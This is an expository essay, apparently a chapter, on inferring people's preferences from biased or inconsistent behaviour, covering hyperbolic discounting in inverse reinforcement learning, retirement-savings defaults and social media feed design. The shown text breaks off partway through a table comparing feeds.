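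An observer who knows that k = 1 learns mainly from the days when Ruth resists the doughnut. At the door of the shop, she will probably go in, whichever food she prefers. The probability is 93.5% if the café meal is worth more to her and 99.97% if the doughnut is, so each doughnut she buys raises the odds for the wrong ranking by only 7%. But about one time in fifteen she will walk on to the café. That would almost never happen if the doughnut were worth 10, so a single such walk multiplies the odds for the right ranking by more than 190.

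### The restaurant map

Evans and colleagues simulate streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. One diner takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut branch on the way. Her choice is hard to explain with a simple account of what she wants, because if she wanted the café she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut she should have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

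A naive agent would behave like this. She discounts hyperbolically but expects her later self to rank the options as she does now, so she doesn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated agent is just as impatient but correctly predicts what she will do when she reaches the shop, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids it. If there were no such route, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut branch, unless she valued the café enough to predict that she would resist. Mathematically, the two differ only in how they predict their own later choices. The naive agent predicts them using delays measured from the present, while the sophisticated agent uses delays measured from the time she will make each choice.

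The program infers what kind of diner would take an observed walk. It describes each possible diner by her beliefs about which restaurants are open, the utilities of the restaurants, her type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her impatience k and her reliability α. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be delicious at first but disappointing afterwards. At the start, the program treats all values within a fixed range as equally likely. It then calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each combination of values and uses Bayes' rule to reweight the combinations.

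The program infers that the diner who turns in at the doughnut shop is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she would not have headed there, but not much more, or she would not have given in. The diner who takes the long way round is harder to interpret when the noodle shop is closed. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations and tracks how they depend on each other, since her liking for noodles affects her route only if she thought she could get some.

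Finally, the program is given three walks by one diner, who eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. It infers a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts, and can only treat the café visit as noise.

### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues had no true answers to check these inferences against, so they compared them with people's inferences, assuming that people judge each other well in simple, familiar situations. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen the diner favour the café on earlier occasions rated several explanations of her behaviour. They rated the explanations that she was giving in to temptation or avoiding it above the explanations that she wanted variety or a long walk.

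In a second experiment, 71 people saw a single walk with no history and wrote their own explanations. Most wrote about mistaken beliefs or simple preferences. For example, the diner might not know about the nearer branch, or might think the other branch sold better doughnuts. Temptation came up less often. For each walk, the program favoured the same three kinds of explanation as the people did.

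The last experiment is the most important one for inferring preferences, but its result is weak. Of the fifty people who saw the three walks, 27 (54%) thought the diner preferred the café, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The program's 59% is a degree of confidence, not a share of people, so its closeness to 54% shows little. Still, if the participants had simply assumed that people like best whatever they choose most often, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

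Evans and colleagues assumed that impatience is a mistake when they put the discounting into the planner and only the meals into the utilities; neither the program nor the judges discovered it. In effect, they treated what Ruth prefers three steps away from the doughnut shop as her real preference, and what she prefers at its door as an error. That seems right for doughnuts and cigarettes, which people often regret. But suppose she plans to spend Sunday on her tax return, then goes to the beach with friends instead and is glad she did. Hyperbolic discounting fits this just as well, and a program that treated her change of plan as weakness would conclude that she really wanted to do her taxes.

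### Slightly wrong models

The simulated diners have exactly the kinds of weakness that the program allows for. Nobody has such a formula for real people, and estimates of how fast they discount future rewards vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Any model an observer uses will therefore be somewhat wrong, and it matters a lot whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward function.

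Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function. But they also proved that, under certain assumptions, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, doubt that those assumptions usually hold. One assumption, that a single reward function fits the data best, is rarely true. They also object to measuring the error by comparing the numbers in two reward functions. If one function gives the café 0.01 and the doughnut −0.01, and the other reverses the signs, the numbers are very close but the recommendations are opposite.

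Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank policies. On their scale, the distance is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they are exactly opposite. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the transition dynamics (how likely each action is to lead to each outcome), there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5. These results cover optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents who discount exponentially.

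An example shows why such small errors matter. Suppose the observer thinks that Ruth multiplies the value of a reward by 0.91 for each step of delay, when the true figure is 0.90. Imagine a reward function that gives her 910 points for entering a certain street and takes away 1,000 when she leaves it a step later. With a factor of 0.91, the later loss is worth 910 now, so the two cancel out. The observer can add this pair to any reward function without changing its predictions, so no data will count against it. With Ruth's true factor, the loss is worth only 900, so she gets a net bonus of 10 points for walking down the street, as much as for the meal at the café. Scaling up both the gain and the loss would make the bonus as big as one likes. Small errors about probabilities have the same effect. Winning 1,000 points if the bus comes and losing 1,000 if it doesn't is worth nothing at even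 odds, but 20 points if the chance of a bus is 51%.

A reward function in which Ruth gains and loses thousands of points by walking down a street is implausible. The theorems are about the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, if the observer can be sure that the true one is not among them. That is hard to be sure of, because many ordinary things, such as a third glass of wine, are pleasant now and unpleasant later.

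Misjudging how noisy someone's choices are does much less harm. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on α multiplied by U. If Ruth picks one food over another 98% of the time, it is worth 4 points more to her when α is 1 and 8 points more when α is 0.5, but it is the better one either way. Skalse and Abate report that for Boltzmann-rational agents, no error in α affects the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a demonstrator who is noisier than expected as one with a rescaled reward function. The method does not apply to people who make no random errors, because their choices reveal only the order of the options.

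Ruth may also change while the observer watches. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, earlier methods that allow for bias assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Someone new in town who eats at a different place every day may just be finding out what she likes.

### Hyperbolic discounting and lost information

Even a perfect model of an impatient person may not be enough to identify that person's preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later gives 30. Suppose the agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t (hyperbolic discounting with k = 1). At first, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home,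 worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive agent buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute agent buys it and sticks to the original plan to exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally cannot work out what an agent would do if she discounted exponentially, and so consistently, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of her type and discounting. Their proof covers almost every environment in which actions make a difference, except when her discounting and exponential discounting agree about the first step.

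Ruth's extra shifts illustrate this. Perhaps saying yes is slightly unpleasant, so she loses 1 point now but gains 4 points the next day from having helped. Or perhaps it gives her 3 points of relief now and she loses 4 points to exhaustion the next day. With k = 1 and a delay of one step, saying yes is worth exactly 1 point in both cases when the phone rings, so she gives the ward manager the same answer. Without discounting, the shift is worth 3 points in the first case and −1 in the second. An assistant meant to help her take the long view would have to encourage her in one case and discourage her in the other, but her answers to the manager don't show which case is real. Bias-aware inference is supposed to find out what she would choose without the bias, but her biased choices may not contain that information.

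### Informative mistakes

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, looked at average performance instead of the worst case and found that mistakes can also make inference easier. They used simulated people because they needed to know the true reward functions. With real volunteers, they would first have had to infer these from what the volunteers did or said, using the assumptions they wanted to test.

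Ruth's walk shows how this can happen. Suppose she makes no random errors, the doughnut is worth 6 and k = 1, but the observer doesn't know what the café meal is worth. If the observer can tell that she set out for the café, they can infer that the meal is worth more than 9. If she then stopped for a doughnut, they can also infer that the meal is worth less than 18. If Ruth were perfectly patient, she would eat at the café whether the meal was worth 7 or 70, so her choice would not put an upper limit on its value.

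In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver tries to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much she cares about speed, so an observer choosing between four possible reward functions did no better than guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead and cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front. From her behaviour, the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about a half. In small random environments, every kind of irrationality they tried, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, was at some strength more informative than perfect rationality.

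Uncertainty can be informative for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that when people must choose between two actions without knowing which is right, their preferences are easier to identify if the decision is more uncertain. Ruth, a nurse, might have to decide at 3 a.m. whether to wake a doctor for a patient. If the patient is obviously fine or obviously in danger, almost any nurse would make the same choice. Her decisions in doubtful cases show how she weighs a needless call against a missed emergency.

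All this depends on the observer's model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had an observer treat biased people as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess, before it saw any behaviour. But an observer that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. These results are compatible with the worst-case theorems, because a method with no guarantee can still usually work. They are encouraging for modelling real people's biases, though they come from small artificial worlds.

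### Learning the biases from data

A program that could learn people's biases would save researchers from having to list them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer that allows only for hyperbolic discounting may instead infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

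Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner. Because of the impossibility theorem, they needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that she plans nearly optimally or that the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Their demonstrators were simulated agents in grid mazes. Some were optimal and others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, with and without random errors. They scored the method by the share of the maximum reward that an assistant would obtain if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward function.

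With the same network throughout, assuming that everyone was optimal gave an average score of 67%, assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational gave 80%, and learning the planner gave between 85% and 90%. But the network only approximated planning, which lowered its scores substantially. For demonstrators who were optimal, the learned planners scored about 87%, while an exact calculation with the correct model scored 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. They expected better networks to reduce this loss, and the one they used is now old.

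They also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrators' actions in new mazes, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are some of the results for optimal demonstrators:

| Model of the demonstrator | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 26% | 98% |
| Learned planner, first trained to plan optimally | 64% | 89% |
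| Learned planner without that training | 72% | 3% |

The method that predicted worst was nearly perfect at finding out what the demonstrators wanted, while the one that predicted best was almost useless for this. Part of the reason is that several moves in a maze are often equally good, so even an excellent model can't always guess which one an agent will take. But the planner without initial training also had nothing to keep it close to sensible planning. Training could settle on any combination of planner and reward function that fitted the behaviour, and the resulting reward function was no use to an assistant.

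Long-term plans make it even easier for a model to predict behaviour accurately while getting the person's values wrong. Suppose Ruth reads a dull textbook every evening for sixty days, and on the next day takes an exam that she needs for a promotion. A model in which she loves dull textbooks predicts sixty of the sixty-one days correctly. A model that includes the promotion but is slightly wrong about which evenings she will be too tired to study may well do worse, and a program that selects models by predictive accuracy will then choose the first model. The mistake would become apparent if the hospital dropped the exam, because Ruth would stop reading.

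However, new situations don't always reveal what a person wants. A smoker who wants to quit but is convinced she would relapse may refuse even a treatment that works. A model in which she simply likes smoking correctly predicts this refusal and nearly everything else she does about cigarettes, but an assistant that relied on it would keep supplying her with them.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) have since applied joint inference to language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave language models 24 different personas and had them play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. From the models' moves, they simultaneously estimated how much weight each persona gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and habits such as looking only one step ahead or repeating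 the previous move. Estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others, whereas preferences from fifteen standard tests did not do so consistently. The inferred priorities broadly matched what the researchers had told each persona to care about, with some discrepancies, but for real people they would have had no such instructions to compare with.

### Language models as observers

The program for the restaurant map was limited to the explanations its designers had given it, but a language model can suggest others. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model list possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. They then applied Bayes' rule to these estimates with ordinary arithmetic.

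In the main example, someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. She most likely prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%, while the same language model answering directly gave it 1.2%. Two other ways of prompting the model made it more confident that she liked Chinese food best, because that was what she ate. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do unaided. But dividing the work this way helped even quite small models.

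In a less artificial test, the program observed four meal choices by a woman called Alice. In three of them, illness or a lack of options kept her from eating her favourite foods. The combined method gave a probability of 37% to two of her true preferences, for Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that she liked plain food.

Related methods infer goals from other kinds of evidence. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), language models use an agent's block-stacking moves to infer which arrangement it is trying to build. After a single uninformative move, one model correctly treated all the candidate goals as equally likely. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that keeps a list of possible goals in plain English, with a probability for each, and updates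 the list during a conversation with the user.

The diners that Gelpí and colleagues studied lacked information, not self-control. Their method could identify temptation in Ruth's behaviour outside the doughnut shop only if the language model included temptation in its list of possible explanations and predicted reasonably well how tempted people behave. It probably would, since people have written a great deal about temptation. But language models also learn stereotypes from human writing, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that a model may propose prejudiced explanations of someone's behaviour. Bayes' rule cannot correct this if the list contains no better explanation.

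## Retirement savers and the default contribution

Ruth's preference between the doughnut and the café meal changes as she gets closer to the doughnut shop. Decisions about saving for retirement can change for a slighter reason, such as an employer choosing a different default. The default is what happens to an employee who does nothing. Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that takes a percentage of an employee's pay. At some workplaces, employees have to fill in a form to join. At others, they join automatically at a rate the employer has chosen, and have to fill in a form to leave or change the rate.

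Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before automatic enrolment with those hired after it. Participation was significantly higher in the later group. A substantial share of that group also kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination few people in the earlier group had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

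People who start work in different years may differ in other ways. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as if the employer added 50 cents to every dollar saved.

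Suppose Ruth's hospital opens a plan like this. If the default is 3% of her pay, she stays at 3%, and if it is 6%, she stays at 6%. The theory of revealed preference implies that she prefers 3% to 6% in the first case and 6% to 3% in the second. The hospital sets only one default, so her record will contain only one of these choices and will look consistent. An assistant that learned from it would mistake the hospital's default for Ruth's preference.

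### Ranking options when choices conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way of judging welfare by a person's choices even when those choices conflict. It describes each choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect what the person does but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to how good the outcome is. The default, the order of the options and any number that someone has just mentioned are all ancillary conditions. Option x beats option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that counts and whatever the ancillary condition.

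Ruth picks 3% over 6% under one default and 6% over 3% under the other, so neither rate beats the other. The criterion can still rank other rates. If she never chooses 20% when either 3% or 6% is available, even if 20% is the default, then both beat 20%. The hospital would know not to put her on 20%, but not which of the two lower rates to choose.

The more the ancillary condition affects choices, the larger the unranked gap. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already owned a mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked about selling, while students who were choosing between a mug and money put the median at $3.12. For someone who would give both answers, the criterion ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but does not rank it against $5. If the two valuations were equal,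 there would be no gap, and the criterion would agree with ordinary revealed preference.

The criterion also never ranks options in a circle. The stamp collector picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If she picks A when all three are available, the criterion ranks A above B and B above C. It leaves A and C unranked, because she chose C from the pair but A from the full set, so nobody can use the ranking as a money pump. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. So anyone who says that 6% is better for Ruth than 3% must overrule the choice she makes when the default is 3%.

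One could avoid the conflict by redescribing the options, as with Erna and the last apple. If "3% as the default" and "3% against the default" were different options, Ruth would be consistent. Bernheim and Rangel reject this because Ruth's choices would then give no guidance to an adviser choosing for her. Someone who has to give Ruth a red car or a green one can ask which she would choose, because the colour stays the same whoever chooses. But nobody else can choose "3%, which Ruth got by leaving the form alone" on her behalf. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the line between an option and the way it is chosen is harder to draw in some other cases, and that different analysts may draw it differently.

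### Discarding choices as mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel let economists narrow the gap by excluding some choices, such as those people make when confused or manipulated. With fewer choices to conflict, the criterion can rank more options. The hard part is justifying each exclusion. In the doughnut case, some would discard Ruth's choice at the shop door, because temptation is close. Others would discard her earlier plan, because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns alone cannot settle such disputes, so settling them requires what Armstrong calls a normative assumption.

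Ruth's two choices look equally suspect. If she stays at 3% because she never opened the envelope, she would stay at 6% for the same reason, and discarding both choices leaves no evidence of what she wants. Economists therefore try to find out why people stick with defaults. If Ruth thinks 3% is the hospital's advice, they could tell her that it isn't and see what she does. Blumenstock and colleagues ran further experiments to separate the possible explanations. They concluded that the main causes were present bias (impatience like Ruth's at the doughnut shop) and the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

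Which default is best depends on why employees keep the default. Suppose a hospital has 100 employees. The best contribution rate is 6% for 40 of them, 3% for 30 and zero for the other 30. Being three points away from the best rate costs an employee the equivalent of $300, and being six points away costs $900. Employees fill in the form to switch to their best rate only if keeping the default would cost them more than $500. This may be because the form is $500 worth of trouble, or because it is only $20 worth of trouble but people keep putting it off unless a lot is at stake.

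| Default rate | Employees who opt out | Total loss if the form costs $500 | Total loss if the form costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $29,000 | $9,800 |
| 3% | 0 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| 6% | 30 | $24,000 | $9,600 |

Employees behave the same way under both explanations, but 3% is the best of these defaults under one and the worst under the other. If people procrastinate, a default that is badly wrong for many of them can be useful because it gets them to act.

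Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, used realistic models to compare default contribution rates under four possible reasons why employees stay at the default: the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring on the default figure. The best default, and how much it mattered, depended on the reason, on which choices they counted as relevant to welfare, and on features of the plan, such as whether employees paid a penalty for not making a choice. Even so, they found fairly robust arguments for two very different defaults, the highest rate that the employer will match and zero. A default of zero goes against the common view that a default should get people saving.

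### The gap between actual and considered choices

A single best default is still a compromise between people who need different things. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that behavioural economists have struggled to allow both for mistakes and for differences between people. They write the mistake as an error term:

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

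D(X) is what a person chooses in circumstances X, which include her preferences. D*(X) is what she would choose if she had all the information she could feasibly get at the time, understood the situation fully and thought it through carefully. This is her considered judgement, which Ludwig and colleagues also call "reflective equilibrium", a term they take from John Rawls, who used it for moral judgements.

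Suppose Ruth and two colleagues, Omar and Mei, are all on the default of 3%. After careful thought, Ruth would save 6%, so her error is −3. Omar has expensive credit card debt and would save nothing until he had paid it off, so his error is +3. Mei would save 3% anyway, so her error is zero.

Someone who relies on revealed preference assumes that everyone's error is zero or close to it, and would leave all three alone. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a higher default, that leaves people free to choose otherwise. Someone who nudges assumes either that everyone errs in the same direction, or that most of the error is in one direction and it is acceptable for some people to end up worse off. Raising the default to 6% would help Ruth, but it would push Omar further into debt if he failed to opt out.

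A traditional recommender system suggests what similar people have chosen. Its designers assume that, among people with the same recorded features, their errors in choosing average out to zero. A system that looked up other nurses of Ruth's age and salary might find that most of them contribute 3% and suggest 3% to her. That would be good advice if some had chosen slightly too much and others slightly too little. But if most contribute 3% because they got the same form, the system will pass their mistake on to her. Ludwig and colleagues warn that predicting behaviour more accurately may simply amplify people's mistakes.

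Raising people's savings rate does not always make them better off, because it leaves them less money for other things. They may spend less on things they hardly notice, but they may also put less aside for a child's education or visit their ageing parents less often. Someone who doesn't realise she has joined a plan may borrow to make up for the smaller pay packet. In a survey of Americans aged 60 to 79, over half wished they had saved more earlier in life. That is a good reason to think many people save too little, but it does not show which people do.

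Considered judgement is a more modest standard than the one in philosophers' ideal-advisor theories, where the imagined chooser may know everything relevant. Ludwig and colleagues do not count a decision as mistaken just because later events turned out badly or the person's tastes changed. A computer could also do much of the person's thinking, provided the result is close to what she would have decided had she done it all herself.

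### Save More Tomorrow

Ludwig and colleagues model this kind of help on Save More Tomorrow, a programme Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. Employees could talk to an investment consultant about their retirement savings and agree in advance to put part of future pay rises into the plan. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 (91%) wanted the help. Among those who met the consultant, 28% accepted an immediate increase in their savings, 56% chose to start saving more at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase.

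The consultant's software usually recommended the highest rate the plan allowed. He had found that the average worker who hears such a figure "shuts down and does nothing", so he first asked people how much more they were willing to save. He limited the recommended increase to 5% unless they were ready for more.

Ludwig and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary default, because the consultant helped people choose rather than picking one outcome for everybody. The results partly support them, since most people wanted help and made different decisions when they got it. But the results don't show that those decisions were close to considered judgements. The consultant's 5% limit may have worked as an anchor. The option of starting at the next pay rise might have appealed to people who had thought carefully about their budgets, but it would also appeal to anyone who finds future sacrifices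 easier to accept than present ones. And once people had signed up, the inertia that keeps others on a 3% default could have kept them in the programme.

Ludwig and colleagues expect computers to offer such help more cheaply and in some ways better, since a program can check every bill and predict risks such as losing a job. It could also explain the options, which sometimes matters a great deal. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. Researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, and failures fell by 7 percentage points, or about 15%. The courts had threatened people with arrest, assuming that those who stayed away did so by choice, but some had evidently not understood the form. When Ludwig and colleagues gave the original form to a language model, it produced a clear version in seconds.

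### Testing for considered judgement

Ludwig and colleagues propose testing whether such help brings people closer to their considered judgement by measuring how stable their decisions are. The designers of a savings assistant could give a small random sample of users different suggestions, or describe the decision to them differently. If Ruth sticks to 6% whether the assistant describes what she will gain in old age or what she will give up now, her decision is more likely to be considered.

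This test resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, because a choice that stays the same however the options are presented is unaffected by ancillary conditions. Usefully, designers can run it on real users. But people's choices can be stable for bad reasons. Someone who deletes every message about pensions will pass the test easily. So will someone who wrongly believes that she will lose her savings if she changes jobs, unless one of the messages corrects her. Ludwig and colleagues call the measure imperfect, and say only that stability might in some circumstances justify assuming that a person has reached considered judgement.

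They also suggest using what psychologists know about particular mistakes. A doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases in a row may commit the gambler's fallacy, so a diagnosis she makes after a mixture of cases is probably closer to her considered judgement. But to correct the biased diagnoses, a program would need to know how much each extra positive case shifts her opinion. Ludwig and colleagues say most findings in behavioural economics give only the direction of a bias. As with the simulated diners, a program that assumed the wrong size of bias could correct too much or too little.

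### Is there a consistent chooser to recover?

Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a considered judgement to find. They criticise what they call preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this pictures a human being as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. Economists use psychology to explain the distortions, but they assume that the inner agent is rational without explaining how its reasoning would produce consistent preferences.

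In their main example, an ordinary man called Joe takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit if the fruit is. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows what the cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it, but he may not be able to work out which matters more. If his reasons don't settle the question, he will still feel Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and following it breaks no rule of reasoning.

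If we required a rational person always to have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily. The cafeteria manager would learn nothing about Joe from that ranking, because Joe has not invented one.

The statistician Leonard Savage had a similar experience with two pairs of gambles. In one pair, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences broke a rule in his own theory of rational choice. He then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered lottery tickets. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, and the other 11 offered the same choice in both pairs. He decided that the 89 tickets were irrelevant and kept his theory, though he still felt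 drawn to his original answers. It is hard to say whether he had uncovered a preference he had held all along or formed a new one because he wanted to be consistent.

Retirement saving has the same difficulty. A good adviser could tell Ruth what each rate would pay her at seventy and what it would cost her each month until then. It is much less clear whether there is a right answer to how many weekends away in her forties are worth a warmer house in her eighties. If careful thought gives her no reason to prefer 3% or 6%, she may reasonably take the default. D*(X) then depends on the default too, so her error is zero at either rate, even though she would fail the stability test.

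Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. In some energy markets, suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, and complicated tariffs often lead customers to miss the cheapest. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity, so we can check customers' choices against an independent ranking. The same would apply if Ruth picked the more expensive of two identical pension funds. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for most of the savings rates that a sensible person might consider.

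Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they do not claim to recover anyone's inner preferences. In their view, choices guide welfare judgements "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Infante and colleagues answer that the criterion is rather unhelpful while so many options remain unranked, and that economists who discard choices made with impaired reasoning are purifying preferences after all. That describes the method fairly, but it does not show that the method needs a complete inner ranking. Economists can discard the choices of people who misread the form and still leave 3% and 6% unranked for those who read it properly, though they then cannot advise which of the two to set as the default.

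In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) divides the attack into three criticisms and questions each of them. The criticisms are that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose, rather than try to satisfy such preferences. Hausman's own position is less exposed to the attack because he does not equate welfare with satisfied preferences. He thinks preferences are better evidence of what is good for people once inattention and similar flaws have been removed. He also denies that sound reasoning must always produce a complete ranking. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

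*The econ within or the econ above* (2022) points out that economists have no explicit consensus on what purified preferences are. They might be something already in Ruth's mind, or a standard that an adviser constructs from her choices and some rules of good reasoning. A constructed standard needs no inner agent, so the psychological objection doesn't apply to it. But the adviser then has to defend the rules, and can't simply tell Ruth that she really wanted 6% all along.

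A savings assistant would face this problem even if it only offered to talk the decision through. It has to mention one rate first, and if Ruth's reasons don't favour a particular rate, she may settle on that one. Its designers could randomise the order to measure how often this happens. They would still have to decide whether to recommend a rate to the users whose answers changed or tell them that either would be reasonable.

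## Social media clicks and chatbot ratings

Ruth may fill in a pension form once in ten years, but in one evening on her phone she makes hundreds of small choices that a social media company can learn from. She stops at one post, scrolls past another and gets into an argument under a third. The company's algorithm uses this record to predict which posts she will click on, watch or reply to, and puts those at the top of her feed. A designer who builds the feed this way to please her is relying on revealed preference, because they are treating two minutes spent on a post as evidence that she wanted to see it.

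### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It never runs out of milk, and sometimes it orders something new that she turns out to like. But she can't leave Doritos alone once they are in front of her, so until now she has kept only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos always go quickly, the pantry orders more and more large bags, and she ends up eating far more than she wants. The manufacturer only wants her to like the pantry enough to buy another one or recommend it to her friends, and nobody has tried to exploit her.

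They call this an inversion problem. Designers care about a mental state, such as what a user wants, but their data record only behaviour, so they have to infer the first from the second. Similarly, a submarine crew using sonar measures how long a sound takes to return and calculates distance from the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If the crew uses the wrong speed, every distance will be wrong, however many pings it sends. Designers also need a theory of why people click, but they easily forget this because the meaning of a click seems obvious.

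Programs that imitate experts have the same problem. A hospital may train a program to read X-rays by predicting radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and the program will learn from the wrong diagnoses as well as the right ones. If the hospital then tests it against more of the radiologists' diagnoses, the program will score higher for reproducing their errors.

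*The Inversion Problem* also describes an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. For black and white users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of the other race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. But when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern. People choose friends more deliberately than they scroll, so the feed had probably learned from quick, automatic reactions. In a laboratory version of the task, people showed more bias when they had less time.

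### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built a mathematical model of such a feed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They assume the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post she has just seen. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness, it wants another post and she keeps scrolling without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, which they call the content's span. Each post is worth v to it on average while it is interested and nothing afterwards. Spending the time it takes to read a post on something else would be worth W to her.

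A visit therefore has two phases. Her real interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she carries on for as long as the impulsive self wants more, which is p/(1 − p) posts on average, and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives:

average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, like the sophisticated diner who avoids the doughnut shop. She doesn't open the app if the net value of using it would be negative.

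Suppose a post is worth 3 to Ruth while she is interested, and her time is worth 1 per post. The table compares five feeds.

| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Net value to Ruth |
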